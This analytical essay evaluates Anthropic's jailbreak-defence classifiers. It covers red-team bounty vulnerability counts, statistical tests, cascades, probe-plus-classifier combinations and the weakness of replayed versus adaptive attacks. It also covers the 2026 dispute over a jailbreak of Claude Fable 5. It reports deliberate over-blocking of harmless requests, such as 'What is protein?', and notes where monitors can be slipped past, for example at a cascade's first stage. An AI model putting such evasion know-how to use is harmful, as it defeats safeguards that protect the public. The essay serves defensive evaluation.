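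Red-teamers had eight target questions, again about weapons. Cunningham and colleagues counted a high-risk vulnerability when one attack got answers to more than five of the questions with half as much detail as the unguarded model gives. Red-teamers found 13 such vulnerabilities in 695,000 queries to the system with separate classifiers and 2 in 226,000 queries to the exchange classifier, about half the rate.

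Four of the 13 attacks got answers to all eight questions, and the red-teamers reported spending an average of 27 hours on them. One attack did the same against the exchange classifier, and it took 100 hours. People therefore found universal jailbreaks in a system much like the original when the refusal rate was practical. This suggests that the prototype resisted such jailbreaks in large part because it blocked so much traffic, although the two programmes used different questions and rewards.

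The exchange classifier had an advantage because it could see the answer as well as the prompt, and the purpose of some prompts becomes clear only once the model starts to respond. Its fit to the training data was no closer, because Cunningham and colleagues reused their standard input classifier with the same weights and did not train it for the new role.

A classifier that sees only the answer can't make up for the missing prompt by fitting its data more closely. If the same answer is harmless after one prompt and harmful after another, the classifier has to give it the same score in both cases. Training for longer would only move that score towards whichever label is more common in the data.

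But more information may not explain the whole gain. The older system used a smaller model to judge answers, while the exchange classifier used a Haiku-sized model for everything and cost about 50% more to run. The two systems also protected different models, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4, though Cunningham and colleagues think this made little difference.

### Whether the difference could be chance

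Fifteen vulnerabilities are not many. The exchange classifier received 24.5% of the queries, so if both systems were equally easy to break, each vulnerability would have a 24.5% chance of being one of its own, and about 3.7 of the 15 should have been. The probability of two or fewer is

0.755^15 + 15 · 0.245 · 0.755^14 + 105 · 0.245² · 0.755^13 ≈ 0.25

If the systems were equally robust, a result at least this favourable to the exchange classifier would therefore occur about a quarter of the time. This calculation assumes that the vulnerabilities are independent, but a red-teamer who finds one successful attack may submit several related ones, which would weaken the evidence.

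Anthropic's two later systems also read whole exchanges. Together, the three systems that do this had 8 vulnerabilities in 993,000 queries. Comparing them with the 13 in 695,000 by the same calculation gives a probability of about 0.045. This is better evidence that the newer designs are harder to break, but weaker evidence of why, because the later systems also used newer language models. Anthropic had also replaced half of the questions, shown red-teamers the old questions with their grading lists, and raised the reward for universal jailbreaks.

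### Cascades and outside experts

An exchange classifier is expensive to run on all traffic. Anthropic's next system was a cascade. The first classifier read every exchange and passed about 10% of them to a second, which was built from Claude Haiku 4.5 and was roughly three times as large as the first. Together with other engineering improvements, the cascade cut computing costs by a factor of 5.4.

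Red-teamers found five high-risk vulnerabilities in 569,000 queries to the cascade, almost exactly the same rate as for the exchange classifier. Each vulnerability took an average of 33 hours to find. The newer second-stage model did not visibly lower the rate, but the cascade can also miss attacks at its first stage, and the counts are too small to detect a modest improvement.

In the bounty, no single jailbreak got answers to all the cascade's questions in as much detail as an unguarded model would give. But a footnote in *Constitutional Classifiers++* reports that expert red-teamers working outside the programme found universal jailbreaks, using automated tools and substantial effort. The bounty therefore shows that its participants did not find a universal jailbreak with the time and tools they had, but better-equipped attackers might.

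Reported discovery times also understate the total effort, because the 33-hour average includes only people who succeeded. A red-teamer who uses a script to send thousands of hopeless variants lowers the rate per query, which makes the system look more robust than it is.

### Combining a probe with a classifier

Cunningham and colleagues then added a linear probe on the protected model. They tested it on about 7,000 recorded red-teaming exchanges, with thresholds again set to refuse 0.1% of WildChat. A probe on every layer missed about 1.4% of the harmful exchanges, almost as few as the classifier built from Haiku 4.5. Averaging the two scores worked clearly better than using either alone.

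Karne found that pairs of monitors can catch more simply by blocking more. Cunningham and colleagues set each combination to the same refusal rate, so that does not explain this gain. They think the probe picks up different signals. Its ranking of the exchanges was less similar to the Haiku classifier's than two text classifiers' rankings were to each other.

The probe was trained on about a quarter of the same data, and more examples did not improve it. Combining the two seems to help because they evaluate the exchange differently, so an attack that fools one often fails against the other. However, Cunningham and colleagues chose the weights that worked best on the test exchanges, which slightly inflates the combinations' results, though equal weights did nearly as well.

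In the final system, the probe screens everything and passes about 5.5% of traffic to the Haiku classifier. For those exchanges, the system combines the log-odds of the two scores:

combined = 0.55 · probe + 0.45 · classifier

Suppose a disguised attack gets log-odds of −2 from the probe (a score of 0.12) and 4 from the classifier (0.98). The combined log-odds are 0.7 (0.67), so a threshold of 0.5 would catch the attack. But this works only if the probe's score was high enough to send the exchange to the classifier.

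### Replaying attacks aimed at another classifier

The people who wrote the 7,000 exchanges were not attacking the probe, which limits the comparison. A new classifier can do well on replayed attacks simply because its mistakes differ from those of the classifier the attackers were targeting.

Suppose an old and a new classifier each miss 5% of possible attacks, independently of each other. Red-teamers attack the old one and save the attacks that get through. When a developer replays those attacks, the old classifier misses all of them and the new one misses 5%. The new classifier looks twenty times better, although attackers who targeted it would find the attacks it misses just as easily.

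In an earlier study of monitors that use little compute, *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use* (2025), Cunningham, Peng and colleagues tested probes and other classifiers for biological-weapons requests on about 4,000 generated attacks and 2,500 prompts from the first bounty. Those red-teamers had been attacking Claude 3.5 models, without access to the new monitors or knowledge of how they worked. The paper includes no adaptive attacks, and it warns that probes might do relatively worse under direct attack, partly because probes sit inside the model that the attacker is manipulating.

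Cascades have a similar problem. On the fixed test, a first stage that uses little compute followed by a strong classifier sometimes did slightly better than the strong classifier alone, because the first stage removed some false alarms. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues caution that this gain may disappear if attackers find it easier to get past the first stage.

The study also contains some evidence about fit. A classifier made by retraining only the last layer of a large model came close to a fully retrained one on the test attacks. Its validation loss was significantly higher than that of fully trained models with the same test performance, so it detected unfamiliar attacks as well as those models despite fitting the training distribution less closely. Validation loss is a reasonable guide to fit here because each classifier saw its roughly 70,000 training prompts only once. The authors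 suggest that the larger underlying model generalised better. Retraining 2, 4, 8 or 16 layers instead of one produced no clear trend.

This is evidence against the idea that the classifier that fits its training data most tightly is the hardest to evade, but only for replayed attacks. Results can be very different when attackers target a classifier directly. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) reported that many published defences failed against attackers who adapted to them.

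### The final system under direct attack

The final system in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, which protected Claude Sonnet 4.5, was tested against adaptive attackers. In an estimated 1,736 hours and about 198,000 attempts, they found one high-risk vulnerability, which took 30 hours to discover. No attack got the model to answer all eight questions with at least half the detail of the unguarded model. In a month-long trial on real traffic, where its verdicts did not affect users, the system flagged 0.05% of queries.

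| System | High-risk vulnerabilities | Queries | Vulnerabilities per 100,000 queries | Real traffic refused | Relative cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 1.87 | 0.073% | 100% |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 0.89 | 0.038% | 150% |
| Cascade | 5 | 569,000 | 0.88 | 0.036% | 27.8% |
| Probe and classifier combined | 1 | 198,000 | 0.51 | 0.050% | 3.5% |

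The newer systems refused less real traffic than the oldest one, so they did not get their lower vulnerability rates by blocking more. The reduction in cost is beyond doubt, but it is less certain that the final system is more robust than the one with separate classifiers. If the two were equally hard to break, red-teamers would still find at most one vulnerability about 15% of the time in the number of queries used to test the final system.

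The estimate in hours is just as rough, because one success in 1,736 hours is compatible, at 95% confidence, with a rate anywhere from one per 300 hours to one per nearly 70,000 hours. Outside experts broke the cascade, which shows that a different group of attackers could get a different result.

### Claude Fable 5's wide safety margin

Anthropic took a more cautious approach with Claude Fable 5, which it released on 9 June 2026. Fable 5 uses the same underlying model as Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic offered only to selected partners because of its hacking ability. Fable 5's safeguards were meant to make that model safe for the public.

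*Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* (2026) describes classifiers that screened each prompt for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and AI model engineering. In Anthropic's own apps, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answered flagged prompts instead. API users got a refusal unless they had turned on this fallback. Handing a prompt to a weaker model inconveniences a user less than refusing it, so a developer can tolerate more false alarms.

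Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a "safety margin", a band of probably harmless requests that the classifiers deliberately block, and says that the company made this margin much larger than in any earlier launch. Understanding AI's *Anthropic's Fable is the most locked-down public model we've ever seen* reports that the question "What is protein?" triggered a switch to a weaker model, though it stopped doing so within days.

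Before the launch, company teams, outside organisations, the US government and the UK's AI Security Institute spent thousands of hours attacking the safeguards. Anthropic reported that none had found a universal jailbreak. Achin Bansal's summary of the launch, *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 Ships Tiered Cyber Safeguards*, says that an external bounty of more than 1,000 hours also found none, and that the fallback rate was below 5%. As with the 2025 prototype, a wide margin makes it hard to tell how much of this robustness came from an accurate boundary.

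### The dispute over ruling out evasion

Three days after the launch, the US government barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Amazon researchers had found a way past Fable 5's safeguards, and Amazon's chief executive had raised it with White House officials, as PBS reported. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it suspended both models for everyone.

The method got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic says that weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities, that every model it tested could reproduce the demonstration, and that the method reached only into the safety margin. CNAS (2026), a US think tank, wrote on 26 June that the severity was still contested. Anthropic called the finding narrow, while the administration stressed that it came from a highly credible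 partner.

The company also objected to the standard itself. Reason's *The White House vs. Anthropic's New AI Model* (2026) quotes the company's argument that recalling models over narrow jailbreaks would essentially stop every leading developer from releasing new ones. The Decoder's *The US government may be asking Anthropic the impossible* questions whether anyone could meet a demand for models that nobody can break. Anthropic considers full robustness "probably impossible". Schneier on Security's *Anthropic's Fable and the State of AI* (2026) argues that no way of preventing harmful use is foolproof.

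Much of the disagreement is about what counts as evasion. Fable 5's safeguards failed within days if evasion includes any answer to a request that the classifier should have blocked, but as of 30 June Anthropic knew of no universal jailbreak. The same question came up when a well-known hacker claimed to have jailbroken Fable 5. Anthropic told SecurityWeek that the published examples did not show a jailbreak of its safety systems.

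Anthropic has since proposed a severity scale for cybersecurity jailbreaks, from 0 to 4. The score depends on how far a jailbreak takes someone beyond existing tools, how many tasks it works for, how easily they can turn it into a real attack, and how easily others could discover it. A jailbreak that reveals nothing beyond existing tools scores 0, even if it gets past the classifier every time. The scale therefore measures danger rather than how hard the classifier is to evade, and a study of closer fit to training data would need to record both.

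The government lifted its restrictions on 30 June, after Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases. Anthropic says researchers from the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the old and new safeguards and found both extraordinarily strong. But the 99% figure is for the technique the classifier was trained to block, so it doesn't reliably show how well the classifier would handle a new one. The new classifier also flagged more harmless coding and debugging requests, so some of the improvement may have come from blocking more requests overall.

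Anthropic later narrowed the margin for biology, so far fewer harmless requests triggered that classifier. Classifiers also protect only the chats they run on. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the company's August 2026 risk report disclosed that its biological-weapons classifiers had not covered the contractor chats for eleven months.
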